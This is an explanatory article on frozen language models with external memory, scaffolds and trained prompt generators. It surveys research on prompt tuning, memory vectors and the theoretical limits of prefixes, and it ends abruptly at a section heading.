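# Frozen language models with external memory and generated prompts: how they work and what they can learn

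## Fixed weights, scaffolds and three meanings of "learn"

A frozen language model is a pretrained language model whose weights stay the same while people use it or adapt it to new work. The weights are the numbers inside a neural network that determine how it turns input into output, and a large model has billions of them. They are set during training, when the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. An algorithm measures the error in these predictions and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After training, developers can leave the weights unchanged and build other parts around the model, such as stores of text, components that compose prompts, and loops that feed results back. This surrounding structure is called a scaffold or, more recently, a harness.

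*Memento-Skills* (Memento-Team, 2026) says that most agents built on language models run on frozen weights because continual retraining is expensive and complicated. Yet people often say these agents learn from their users. Whether "learn" is the right word depends on what changes, where the change is stored, and which later tasks benefit from it.

### Tokens, context and in-context learning

A language model processes text that software has split into tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rare word or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software generates text by picking one of these tokens, adding it to the sequence and running the model again.

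The context window is the maximum length of the sequence a model can take in at one time. Everything the model is given in a call, including instructions, the user's request, documents and the conversation so far, has to fit in it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that the usual architecture, the transformer, relates every token to every other, which makes n² pairs for n tokens, so ten times the text means a hundred times the pairs. Models also recall details less accurately as the window fills. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that a model on its own has no memory between calls.

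Within a single call, though, context can change behaviour a great deal. *PromptChainer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a prompt that pairs the genre jazz with Louis Armstrong, then names the genre country and leaves the artist blank. A model will probably fill in a country singer such as Garth Brooks, even though it wasn't trained specifically to look up musicians. The example in the context defines the task, and the knowledge of country singers comes from the weights. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour caused by examples or information in the context, with no change to the weights. The change lasts only while that material is in the context.

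Freezing a model means leaving its weights unchanged. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giant Frozen Language Models* (Levine, Dalmedigos and colleagues, 2022) uses the word in this sense. The opposite is fine-tuning, further training that changes the weights or adds a small set of new ones inside the network.

### The system in two lines

Two lines of notation cover nearly every system of this kind:

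y ~ p_θ(y | g(x, M))

M ← u(M, x, y, feedback)

Here x is a new input, y the output, θ the model's weights and M the external memory, which is the information the system keeps outside the weights for later calls. The function g builds a context from x and M. The model turns that context into a probability distribution over outputs, and the system draws y from it. The function u then computes a new M from the old M, x, y and any feedback, such as a user's correction or a failed test, while θ stays fixed.

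Each of these roles can be filled in very different ways. In the simplest case, g puts a fixed instruction before the user's request. It can also be a search engine that picks passages out of a store, or a small trained network that outputs vectors in place of words. Such a network has its own weights, so training does take place, and "frozen" describes only the large model. M may hold a document collection, notes on earlier attempts, a library of working programs, or the current wording of the system's own instructions. In ordinary document retrieval, u does nothing between questions unless somebody edits the collection. In a system that keeps notes, u is a separate call to the same model, which turns feedback into a few sentences for later use. In automatic prompt search, u tries new wordings or new scaffold code and keeps what scores better. When a system runs the model several times on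 one problem, the output of each pass goes into M, and g feeds it into the next pass.

The first line implies that if two different memories lead g to build the same context for some input, the model's output distribution for that input is the same. A stored item therefore affects the output only if it, or something computed from it, reaches the context. Whatever reaches the context can only select among the behaviours that θ supports. How wide a range of behaviours this allows is a hard theoretical question.

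*Memento-Skills* has a close published relative of this notation. Its system observes a task, reads from memory, acts, gets feedback and writes to memory, and its formula for the probability of taking action a in situation s is

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p_LLM(a | s, c)

where the sum runs over the stored items c. The factor μ is the probability that retrieval selects item c, and p_LLM is the frozen model's probability of choosing a once c is in front of it. The paper also contains a comic dialogue, in which a student objects that the whole thing is just "a for-loop with a vector store". Mechanically he is about right. The policy π nevertheless changes whenever M does.

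### What the weights hold and what the scaffold holds

Training stores grammar, vocabulary, general facts, habits of reasoning and the ability to follow instructions in the weights. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that the model can use all of this without a lookup, and that one model can answer a medical question and then debug a program. Weights are poorly suited to information that has to change separately from the rest. To update one fact, such as the name of a head of state, a developer must retrain the model or edit its weights, at the risk of side effects elsewhere. It is also impossible to find out what the weights contain on a given subject by reading them directly.

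The scaffold holds records, instructions, control flow and access to tools. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output and leaves nearly everything else to the harness, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its state, when it checks the work and when it stops. Zhou and colleagues use an idea from the psychologist Donald Norman to explain why storing information outside the model helps. A shopping list replaces the task of recalling the items with the easier task of recognising them, without enlarging the shopper's memory. Retrieval similarly lets a model use a fact placed in its context instead of having to produce it from its weights.

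Beren Millidge's essay *Scaffolded LLMs natural language computers* (2023) compares a scaffolded language model to a computer. The model is the processor, the context window is the working memory, the external store is the disk, and the scaffold code is the program. By this measure GPT-4, with its window of 8,000 tokens, was roughly at the level of a Commodore 64. Millidge notes that the comparison fails in one respect, because a processor instruction gives the same result every time, while a request for a summary has many acceptable results and the model's reliability varies. A more important difference for the question of learning is that a language model's weights contain a great deal of knowledge about the world, while a processor contains none. So when a scaffolded system does something well, it is hard to tell how much of the success comes from the weights and how much from the rest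 of the system.

Much of an agent's performance can come from the model, even when the scaffold is small. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has a scaffold of roughly 100 lines, consisting of one loop, one prompt template, one tool, a list of messages and two limits. Its reported scores on a standard test of software repair are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, though the scores come from different models and dates. The larger systems mostly add safety controls, error recovery, cost management and room for extensions.

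### Keeping a fact, returning tasks and unseen tasks

In discussions of these systems "learn" has at least three meanings, and a system can satisfy one without the others.

The weakest meaning of "learn" is keeping a fact: the system is given a piece of information and can produce it later. A stronger meaning is doing better on returning tasks, which are kinds of task the system has met before, but with new inputs. A stored answer isn't enough for these, because the new input changes the answer. The most demanding meaning is doing better on unseen tasks, which are kinds of task the system has never met. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) is a benchmark that measures returning and unseen tasks separately and calls the two abilities memorization and generalization. For all three meanings, the natural comparison is the same system with M emptied, since otherwise one mistakes what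 θ could do from the start for something the system learned.

To illustrate the differences, suppose a furniture shop gives only store credit, never cash, for returned made-to-measure items, and this rule appears nowhere in the model's training data. On Monday a customer asks for her money back on a made-to-measure shelf. M contains nothing about such refunds, so the model follows common retail practice and drafts a cash refund. An employee corrects the draft, and u adds a line to M saying that made-to-measure items get store credit, never cash.

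On Tuesday a new employee asks what the shop's policy is. The function g puts the stored line into the context, and the model answers correctly. The system has kept a fact, which a text file would have done equally well.

On Wednesday a different customer wants to return a made-to-measure table. The task is the same as before, but the input is new. Retrieval must find the refund line even though the request concerns a table and not a shelf, and the model must then apply it. Suppose M contains this line and one about delivery hours, and retrieval picks the refund line with probability 0.9. The model offers store credit with probability 0.95 when the refund line is in the context, and with probability 0.10 when the other line is, the same as on Monday. The *Memento-Skills* formula gives the chance of a correct reply as 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865, up from 0.10 before the correction. The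 system does better when the task returns, and in that sense it has learned. Deleting the refund line would bring the chance back down to 0.10, so the improvement is stored in M. The ability to apply a written rule to a new case was already in the weights.

On Thursday the employee asks for a draft contract with a timber supplier. Nothing in M is relevant to it, so the draft is no better than it would have been on Monday. One stored correction therefore shows that the system can keep a fact and, if retrieval works, improve on a task that returns, but it gives no evidence about unseen tasks. To show improvement on those, M would need to contain something that also applies to them, perhaps a note to ask before assuming because this shop often departs from trade custom, and that note would have to make the contract measurably better.

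Commercial tools work much like the invented shop. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, its programming agent, describes an "auto memory" of notes that the model makes from a user's corrections and preferences. Every session starts by loading up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to these notes. Sometimes a person does the work of u. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto keeps a file of instructions for his coding agents, in which each line is meant to correct one bad behaviour. He reports in *My AI Adoption Journey* (2026) that the file "almost completely resolved them all". This is one practitioner's impression, and it concerns repeated mistakes.

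### Why developers freeze the weights

The oldest technical reason for freezing a model is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when training on something new changes the weights that supported them. This cannot happen to a frozen model because its weights don't change. Levine and colleagues add that teaching a fine-tuned model a new task may damage its performance on the tasks it already handles. The safe course is to retrain it on all the tasks together, which in 2022 could cost millions of dollars each time. Adding new parts outside a frozen model leaves its existing abilities intact.

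Forgetting remains a problem in 2026, but perhaps a more tractable one. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old training data in with the new, but outsiders often have no access to the old data. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the forgetting to the vectors a model uses to score candidate next tokens, specifically those for tokens that rarely occur in the new data. A one-line change to the training algorithm prevented between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in seven stable configurations, without replay and without hurting the new learning. Freezing θ prevents all forgetting in θ, but a poorly designed u can still overwrite a good note with a bad one, or accumulate so many notes that retrieval picks the wrong ones.

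Freezing the weights is also economical, because one model on a company's servers can serve many uses, with only the small outside parts differing between them. Privacy and personal differences are further reasons. Zhou and colleagues observe that a single set of weights serves millions of users and has no way to distinguish between them. If the furniture shop's rule went into shared weights, it could affect refunds at every other shop. In M, the rule stays with the shop, where an employee can read, correct or delete it. A single correction is also enough for a note, whereas even a few are usually too little to train on safely.

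Developers often have to leave the weights frozen because many of the strongest models are available only over a network, from companies that keep the weights on their own machines. Some of these companies offer fine-tuning as a service, on terms they set. Otherwise the customer controls only the context.

Freezing also has drawbacks. The system must supply its stored knowledge again at every call, which takes up computing time and space in the context window. Levine and colleagues, who argue for frozen models, concede that the leading frozen-model techniques at the time often performed worse than fine-tuning.

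### From "scaffold" to "harness"

AISafety.info, an educational site, defines a scaffold as code built around a model to augment its capabilities, typically excluding anything that alters the model's internals. The site calls the term's origin unclear and names *PromptChainer* as one early use. *PromptChainer*, a 2022 paper by Wu and colleagues, uses "scaffolds" for aids that support the human author more than the model, such as help with debugging a chain of prompts. Levine and colleagues' "external scaffolding", from the same year, is much closer to the present sense. In April 2023, when AutoGPT had made it popular to run a model in a loop, Millidge wrote of "scaffolded" systems and preferred the word to "agentized" because not every such program is an agent.

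*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) traces the word "harness" from the Old French *harneis*, meaning war gear, to the straps that tie a draught horse to a cart. Software engineers later used it for the equipment that runs a program under test, and machine-learning researchers for the suites that run a model through a benchmark. The phrase "harness engineering" came into use in February 2026. Hashimoto used it on 5 February, unsure whether the industry already had a term. Six days later, OpenAI published Lopopolo's post *Harness engineering* (2026), about a product whose code was all written by the company's coding agent, Codex. Barbaste and colleagues credit Trivedy, a LangChain engineer, with defining the term and popularising the formula "Agent = Model + Harness".

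Sources define "scaffold" and "harness" differently. Hugging Face's glossary uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and context management that the model works from, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and executes its tool requests. Barbaste and colleagues treat the words as near-synonyms, but when they distinguish them, they use "scaffold" for the structural code and "harness" for the finished product. De Macedo sets four conditions for a harness: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that act on an environment; management of the context; and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. By that test, a system that retrieves a document and answers once has a scaffold but no harness.

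All these definitions separate the model from everything around it, but in practice the two are developed together. Willison (2026) noted in February that Gabriel Chua of OpenAI had acknowledged that the company trains its Codex models directly for the Codex harness. The weights of such a model may stay fixed while it is in use, but training has already fitted its behaviour to one scaffold. A test that swaps in another scaffold therefore also changes how well the model and scaffold fit each other.

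## Small trained networks that feed vectors to a frozen model

A context can contain vectors in place of words because a language model's first step is to replace each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (often several thousand) learned in training. Every later layer works on such lists, and the arithmetic is the same whether or not a list belongs to a real token. A prompt made of trained vectors, which need not correspond to any words, is called a soft prompt, to distinguish it from a hard prompt made of ordinary tokens. Soft prompts have the practical advantage that an algorithm can improve a vector in small steps, as it does with weights, whereas it can't change one word into another gradually.

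### Training a prompt instead of writing one

Brian Lester and colleagues introduced prompt tuning in 2021. The method puts a block P of trainable vectors in front of the input's embeddings E(x), runs the frozen model on the combined sequence, and calculates how improbable the model makes the right answer y:

L(P) = −log p_θ(y | [P; E(x)])

It then moves P a small step in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this over the training examples:

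P ← P − η · ∂L/∂P

Here η is the step size. To find ∂L/∂P, the algorithm works backwards from the answer through every frozen layer, so the frozen weights are part of the calculation even though they never change. Whoever trains P therefore needs access to the model's internals. In *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs*, Jeong (2026) describes the frozen network as a fixed function that supplies a fixed gradient signal.

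Prefix-tuning, which Xiang Lisa Li and Percy Liang published in the same year, uses the same principle but adds trained vectors at every layer, so they affect the deeper layers directly. The next section covers theorems on what such vectors can make a frozen model do.

Prompt tuning trains few numbers relative to the size of the model. J1-Large, a seven-billion-weight model from AI21 Labs, uses embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so a soft prompt of 400 vectors has about 1.6 million trained numbers. Levine and colleagues report that prompt tuning is competitive with fine-tuning on a single dataset if the model is large enough, but that it did worse when they used one prompt for dozens of tasks.

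### A different prompt for every input

A likely reason is that soft prompts trained separately for different tasks lie far apart in the embedding space, so no single prompt suits them all. Levine and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed prompt P with p(x), the output of a small network that processes the input before the frozen model does. They call this method input-dependent prompt tuning, and the small network is a prompt generator.

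The input first goes through T5-base, a frozen encoder of about 110 million weights that turns a text into one vector per token. T5 has its own soft prompt of 330,000 trained numbers, which adapts it to this job. T5's output is as long as the input, but the large model needs a prompt of fixed length, so a cross-attention layer converts it. Attention scores a query vector against a set of key vectors, uses softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and averages a set of value vectors with those weights. Here the queries are 400 trained vectors, and the keys and values come from T5's output, so the layer produces 400 vectors for an input of any length. Two further attention layers combine information across the 400 vectors, and a final matrix converts each one from T5's 768 numbers to the 4,096 that J1-Large requires. The three attention layers have about 7 million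 trained weights each and the matrix has 3 million, which makes about 25 million in all with T5's prompt. Running the generator adds about 1% to the time J1-Large takes.

Levine and colleagues trained the generator on the same 55 datasets that Victor Sanh and colleagues had used to fine-tune T0++, a model with 11 billion weights. With the generator trained on about half as many examples as T0++, the frozen J1-Large averaged 61.9 on the test sets and T0++ averaged 61.6. Its two large wins over T0++ were on tasks that ask for a label, judging sentiment (91.9 against 84.6) and recognising paraphrases (66.8 against 62.9). It did worse on two tasks that ask for longer writing, summarization (35.9 against 40.0) and structure-to-text, or turning a table of facts into prose (50.7 against 57.9). The averages leave out one dataset, on which T0++ scored 33.3 and J1-Large scored 98.8, because Levine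 and colleagues suspected that T0++ had never trained on it.

The two systems differ in much more than freezing, as Levine and colleagues acknowledge. T0++ is larger, has a separate encoder, and started from a model pretrained on 1.1 trillion tokens, against 300 billion for J1-Large. These differences favour T0++. J1-Large has the longer context window, which favours the generator, so the team dropped the training examples that didn't fit into T0++. Isolating the effect of freezing would require fine-tuning J1-Large itself on the same data. The comparison does show that a frozen model with a small trained network attached can match a good fine-tuned model of its time.

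The generator's advantage over ordinary prompt tuning is less clear. In the trial runs, which used a tenth of the training data, the best fixed prompt averaged 61.7 on the development sets and the best generator 63.1. The generator also has about fifteen times as many trained weights, so some or all of the gain may come from its size rather than from adapting to the input.

The generated prompts give some idea of what the generator learned. Levine and colleagues measured the cosine distance between prompts, which is zero for vectors that point in the same direction. The average distance was about 0.03 for two inputs from the same dataset with the same task wording, 0.07 when the wording differed, and about 0.16 when the datasets differed. So the generator mostly identified which of its training datasets an input came from and produced a suitable prompt. Sanh and colleagues had evaluated their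 models only on tasks held out from training, but Levine and colleagues tested theirs on new inputs from the training tasks, so their result applies to tasks the generator had already seen.

### Vectors that carry earlier text forward

Unlike Levine and colleagues' generator, the one Rakotonirina and Baroni (2024) built in *MemoryPrompt* keeps information from one input to the next. They cut a long text into segments and ran a frozen model on one segment at a time. After each segment, they used a small recurrent network, which updates an internal state at every step, to convert the model's final vector into five new vectors, which they put in front of the next segment.

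Each test text was a list of 150 to 190 statements, some of which revised earlier ones, for instance about who works for which company. Each question was about the latest version of one fact. With the five vectors, OPT-125M, a very small model, answered 92% of the questions correctly when no other fact in the list could change. The best of the larger models, with the whole text in its context, answered 42% correctly. But the larger models had only a few worked examples, while the recurrent network had trained on almost 27,000 such lists. OPT-125M's score fell to 26% when the list contained 25 to 50 other changeable facts, apparently because five vectors were too few for that many. Picking at random among the values the text had given for the fact would have scored 31%.

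Rakotonirina and Baroni also tested whether the vectors disturbed the model's other knowledge. With the vectors attached, OPT-125M changed its answers on 13% of unrelated facts, compared with 97% for a rival design that fine-tuned the model. Freezing the weights therefore limits the damage but doesn't fully prevent it. Removing the vectors restores the original model exactly.

Jeong's 2026 paper compares six ways of giving Flan-T5-XL, a frozen model with three billion weights, a memory that lasts across conversations. In most of the designs the memory is a table of 64 vectors, or 640 in a larger version. Four of the six update it after each turn of the conversation by the rule

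P_t = 0.95 · P_{t−1} + AᵀV

where V contains vectors computed from the new turn and A says how strongly each of them matches each row of the table. The designs differ mainly in where the memory enters the frozen model: in front of the input, or as extra items for its later attention layers. Only the part that reads the memory learns. The part that writes to it uses random numbers that stay as they were at the start, since training it would mean tracing gradients back through the whole conversation.

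Jeong tested the designs on LoCoMo, a set of very long conversations with questions about them, and compared each design's performance before and after setting its memory to zero. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the memory achieved. With 64 vectors, three designs scored close to zero and the other three averaged between 9% and 12%. With 640 vectors, all six averaged between 8% and 12%.

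There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The score counts a gain on a question but sets a loss to zero, so a memory that changed answers at random would still get a positive score. The update rule also shrinks whatever the system wrote to 0.95²⁵⁶, or about two millionths, of its original strength after 256 turns. Yet one design that uses this rule scored 9% on questions whose oldest evidence was at least 256 turns back, the same as on evidence from 64 turns back. Unless later turns repeated the facts, the gain probably came from something other than remembering them.

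A more informative comparison is with the plain Flan-T5-XL, which scored 6.4% on these questions, measured by word overlap with the right answer. Attaching an adapter with an empty memory lowered the score by 2.4 to 4.2 points. Jeong calls this loss modest, but it is at least a third of the plain model's score. With the memory filled, the best design scored 6.8 points above the plain model, while the three that failed at the smaller size lost nearly all of the plain model's score. Jeong presents the work as a low-budget pilot, with one dataset and one training run per design. It doesn't compare the designs with simply storing the conversation as text.

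A second paper, *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (Jeong, 2026), adapts the designs to GPT-2. This model has no attention layers for outside material, so the memory has to enter in the form of earlier tokens, pass through newly inserted attention layers, or be added directly to the model's internal vectors. The paper reports success here too, but its scores for the oldest evidence match those for Flan-T5-XL to the second decimal, for all six designs and both memory sizes, even though the model and the definition of the score are different. The paper is useful for its designs, but its numbers can't count as independent evidence.

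### Why injected vectors often have no effect

*Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) shows how hard it is to make a frozen model use the vectors injected into it. Wind set out to give a frozen Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba with four billion weights, a memory for facts about its user. Suppose the user writes that she works as an architect. Small trained networks, called adapters, detect that the sentence is about the user, classify the relation as "profession" and store a vector for "architect" in the matching slot. The memory has room for 256 people, places and other entities, with 13 relations each. When she later asks what she does for a living, other adapters identify the relation, and ordinary program code looks up the slot. The frozen model must then output "architect", and Wind's first four attempts at this step failed.

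Adding the average of the fact's embeddings to the model's hidden states, the vectors that pass between its layers, had no visible effect. A projection from facts to hidden states converged in training but didn't change the output either. Overwriting the hidden states near the end of the network produced loops such as "Mark Mark Mark". An injector trained as a single unit got every training fact right and every new one wrong. Wind's explanation is that pretraining has fitted the layers to the hidden states the model itself produces, so vectors from elsewhere either have no effect or disrupt its output.

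The solution uses a part of the model that already connects vectors to words. In its last step, a language model compares the final hidden state with a matrix that has one row per token, and the better the match with a row, the more probable that token becomes. Pushing the hidden state in the direction of the row for "architect" therefore makes the model more likely to output "architect". Wind takes this row, scales it from a length of about 1 to about 700, the length of a hidden state, and adds it as an extra item to the attention in layer 35 of 36. It does this only for the first word of the reply, because otherwise the loops return. The method got 7 of 8 new facts right, while a trained encoder got none, although it had learned all 68 of its training facts. Eight facts are very few, but it makes sense that the method did better, since the rows need no training and exist for every token.

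This is more a workaround than a solution, because the answer arrives one layer before the end. The first 34 layers can't reason with it, so the adapters and program code have to do the reasoning beforehand. The method also handles only one-token answers, which excludes answers such as "New York". On Wind's own test of 132 cases, the system answered 94.4% of the 54 easy ones, 45.2% of the 42 medium ones and 19.4% of the 36 hard ones. The weakest part was classifying relations. The adapter for this had reached 100% on its small training task, but the system identified only 47.3% of the relations correctly on the test. Wind reports no comparison with another memory system.

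Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *TokenMem*, offer a more general explanation of why information placed in a context can go unused. It starts from the fact that attention weights add up to one. If S_K is the total of the exponentiated scores for the tokens of an inserted passage, and S_X the total for all other tokens, then the passage's share of the attention is

A_K = S_K / (S_K + S_X)

With S_K = 1 and S_X = 9, the passage gets a tenth of the weight. If S_X rises to 99, the same passage gets a hundredth. Yu and colleagues suggest, as one plausible mechanism, that S_X is large when the model's weights already hold strong associations for the question, so the passage loses influence just when it contradicts what the model learned in training.

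TokenMem therefore gives the passage an attention calculation of its own. The memory holds ordinary text passages, and the system retrieves the one that best matches the question. The frozen model processes this passage separately, and the system keeps the resulting hidden states m from every layer. While the model works on the question, an added step after each layer computes

h_out = h + W · CrossAttn(h, m)

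where h is the layer's normal output. The attention weights inside CrossAttn cover the passage alone, so they add up to one whatever the question contains. The matrix W acts as a gate and is the only thing that training changes, with 3 to 7 million weights over all layers. It starts at zero, so at first the model behaves as if there were no memory.

A separate calculation gives the passage full weight within its own channel, but W still determines how much of the result gets through. Yu and colleagues found that W's training made most of the difference. They first trained it on 50,000 questions about recent news that required the passage. In a second stage, they added questions with false passages and rewarded the answers those passages supported. The second stage raised the rate at which Qwen3-8B followed false passages from 2.4% to 40.2% on school science questions and from 20.0% to 61.5%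 on medical questions.

The table compares TokenMem with retrieved text placed in the prompt. The first two columns give accuracy on news questions with correct passages, and the others give the percentage of answers that followed a false passage.

| Model | News: text | News: TokenMem | Science: text | Science: TokenMem | Medical: text | Medical: TokenMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95.4 | 85.3 | 20.0 | 69.0 | 52.3 | 70.2 |
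| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 90.2 | 19.4 | 40.2 | 47.4 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.6 | 88.4 | 19.1 | 83.5 | 47.6 | 84.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 91.7 | 69.2 | 25.6 | 41.2 | 45.4 | 27.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 95.1 | 80.0 | 32.9 | 47.5 | 60.7 | 61.8 |

A model that follows a passage can repeat its errors. One false passage stated that a petrol engine converts potential energy into nuclear energy. Qwen3-8B gave this as its answer with TokenMem, but when the passage was in its prompt, it correctly answered that chemical energy becomes thermal energy. Yu and colleagues want the model to follow the memory, because a user who writes a fact into it has authorised that fact, as with a database entry. That is reasonable for a revised regulation or a new drug guideline. When the passages were correct, ordinary text gave higher accuracy than TokenMem for all five models.

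The comparison also favours TokenMem in two ways. The prompt version compressed each passage to 64 tokens, while TokenMem could use up to 256, and only TokenMem was trained to follow false passages. Yu and colleagues did not fine-tune the model for the prompt version because that would have changed its weights. But they could have kept the weights frozen and trained a soft prompt on the same false passages, then placed it before the text. Without that test, it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the separate channel and how much from the training on false passages.

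### Sixteen vectors for a whole collection

Unlike TokenMem, which uses one passage at a time, *MEMORILLA* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026) draws on every document in a collection and still adds only 16 vectors to the context. It splits the collection into chunks, such as a conversation or a paragraph, and a frozen encoder turns each chunk into a single vector of 2,560 numbers. These vectors are the external memory. Adding a document requires computing its vectors but no further training.

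For each question, a trained module with 194 million weights starts from 16 learned vectors and adjusts them to the question. The adjusted vectors then serve as queries in two rounds of attention over all the stored vectors. A final matrix converts the results to the input size of the frozen Qwen3-8B, and the system puts them in front of the question. Unlike the prompts from Levine and colleagues' generator, these depend on a memory of the documents as well as on the input.

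The module trained on nearly two million exercises in reconstructing paraphrased Wikipedia passages, then on 1.3 million questions and summaries, and finally on the training sets of the eight benchmarks Fallahpour and colleagues used to evaluate it. It averaged 49.7, higher than every alternative they compared, including retrieving text and putting the full collection in the context. Its largest lead was on PersonaMem-v2, where the system has to infer a user's preferences from past conversations. It scored 44.6% there, compared with 27.9% for the full history in the context and 25.6% for no history. The module hadn't trained on any of the test users.

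It was weaker where exact wording mattered. On questions about novels and film scripts, it scored 7.0 points higher than the 50 best-matching passages when the question began with "how" and 4.9 higher for "why", but 3.5 lower for "who". On PubMedQA, whose documents are short enough to fit easily into the context, it got 59 of 100 questions right, compared with 67 for the full text. A single vector per chunk probably preserves the gist but loses names and figures.

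Most of the alternatives were not trained on the benchmarks, so part of Memorilla's lead may come from practice with these kinds of question. xRAG, which retrieves one chunk and converts it into one vector, did have such training and averaged 41.9. The comparison with xRAG is a better guide to the value of Memorilla's design, although xRAG's trained part is also much smaller.

### What training stores in the added network

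In a system like Memorilla, the added network's weights φ and the memory M can change while θ stays fixed. Training sets φ, and afterwards M can grow without further training. To measure how much each contributes, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed.

Fallahpour and colleagues ran this test on FactKG, a benchmark of claims to judge as true or false using stored facts. With the smaller Qwen3-4B as the frozen model, Memorilla scored 82.6%. When they replaced all the stored vectors with random noise, the score fell by 5.9 points, to about 76.6%, so most of the system's performance on this benchmark didn't depend on the stored facts. Another version of the module, which had access to the documents but not the question, scored 78.7% with real documents and practically the same with noise. It had evidently learned to do without the documents and had become something close to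 a fixed soft prompt for judging claims of this kind, yet it scored within four points of the full system.

As a control, Fallahpour and colleagues trained 268 million added weights inside Qwen3-4B on the same questions without any documents. Memorilla did better than this control on the main measure of all eight benchmarks, though the difference was within noise on two. Training on the questions alone therefore doesn't account for Memorilla's results.

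Fallahpour and colleagues also placed a module of the same design in an agent that plays TextWorld, a set of text adventure games in which a player explores rooms and uses objects to reach a goal. After every turn, the system stored that turn as a new document and condensed the whole history into eight vectors. The frozen model also had the full history in its context as text, so the vectors added no information. The researchers trained only the module, using reinforcement learning, which rewards choices that lead to a win. On games outside the training set, the average success rate rose from 18.6% to 24.2%. With an untrained module it fell to 15.3%, so adding vectors without training the module was harmful. The improvement came from φ, where training had stored a way of presenting the history that helped the frozen model act on it. A fixed soft prompt trained on the same rewards might also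 have helped, but the experiment didn't include one.

Fallahpour and colleagues describe this as teaching an agent a new environment without overwriting prior knowledge. This is true of the base model, but φ is also a network, and further training can overwrite what it has learned. The TextWorld module started from random weights and trained on one family of games, so the experiment did not test whether a single module could learn a second family without losing what it learned from the first.

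## What a prompt can and cannot make fixed weights do

Since 2023, researchers have been proving theorems about how far a prompt can change what fixed weights compute, and the results seem to conflict at first. Some show that a prompt can make a single transformer compute almost any function, while others show that there are pairs of examples a given transformer can't fit with any prompt, however long.

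Most of the theorems concern one prompt P placed before every input x of a task. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) point out in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that the usual methods form a hierarchy. Every text prompt is equivalent to a soft prompt made of its token embeddings, and every soft prompt is equivalent to a prefix with vectors at every layer. So if no prefix can achieve something, no soft prompt or text prompt can either.

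### What a prefix changes in an attention layer

Suppose that one position in an attention layer gives three input tokens 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention. Now put a prefix vector in front of the input, and suppose it receives half of the attention. The three tokens drop to 30%, 15% and 5%, but their ratio is still 6:3:1. Petrov and colleagues express the effect on the layer's output as

t′ = α · v + (1 − α) · t

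where t is the output without the prefix, v a vector computed from the prefix alone, and α the share of attention the prefix receives. The input affects α but not v, so the prefix can only pull the output towards a fixed vector. Several prefix vectors allow a pull in more directions. In the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, however, the division of attention among the prefix positions hardly varied with the input. Fine-tuning has no such restriction, because it changes the matrices that determine which token receives the most attention.

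In an experiment to test the effect of this restriction, a transformer with one layer and one attention head learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning it to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, but training a one-vector prefix for the same task gave 0%. The model gave most attention to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that order.

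Prefixes did much better when the model already had the necessary skills. Petrov and colleagues trained another small model on four tasks (sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one and adding two), with nothing in the input to show which task was wanted. It got each task right about a quarter of the time. A one-vector prefix raised this to between 90% and 98% on the chosen task. With a deeper model trained on the same four tasks, a 12-vector prefix reached 93% on a new task, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, but only 1% on another, replacing each number with the number of times it occurs, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1.

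Petrov and colleagues also tried LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix and trains only the thin matrices. On a four-layer model, LoRA reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trained values reached 0%, so the prefix didn't fail because it had too few trained values. They concluded that prompting can elicit and combine skills from pretraining but may not be able to teach a task that requires new attention patterns.

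The formula for t′ assumes that the prefix leaves the layer's other inputs unchanged, which is guaranteed only in the first layer. The second layer receives first-layer outputs that the prefix has already shifted. Petrov and colleagues calculated that this shift adds terms to the attention score between two positions, and that each term depends on at most one of the two positions. The prefix can therefore make the second layer favour some tokens over others. It can only scale the part of the score that depends on both positions together, whereas fine-tuning can change its form.

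Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, doubt that fixed attention patterns explain why prefixes do badly on large models. They trained prefixes for two models, with three and seven billion weights, and found that attention among the input's own tokens in the final layer had changed considerably. In the smaller model, they also compared hidden states with those of the original model, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.88 with 16 prefix vectors, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64. The evidence is fairly thin, because the attention maps come from only two inputs and the similarity of hidden states measures attention only indirectly. Still, Petrov and colleagues' own calculation suggests that attention would change in a deep model.

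Wang, Chen and colleagues blame α instead. When the prefix is long and the input is short, α is large and the output depends too little on the input. In the opposite case, α is small and the prefix has little effect. They replaced the prefix with a trained matrix whose contribution is added after the attention calculation, much as TokenMem gives a retrieved passage its own channel. Over six tests with few training examples, this scored 29.4 percentage points higher than prefix-tuning and 8.1 higher than LoRA. The matrix is also more flexible than a prefix, so removing the trade-off may account for only part of the gain.

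### Two examples that no prompt can fit

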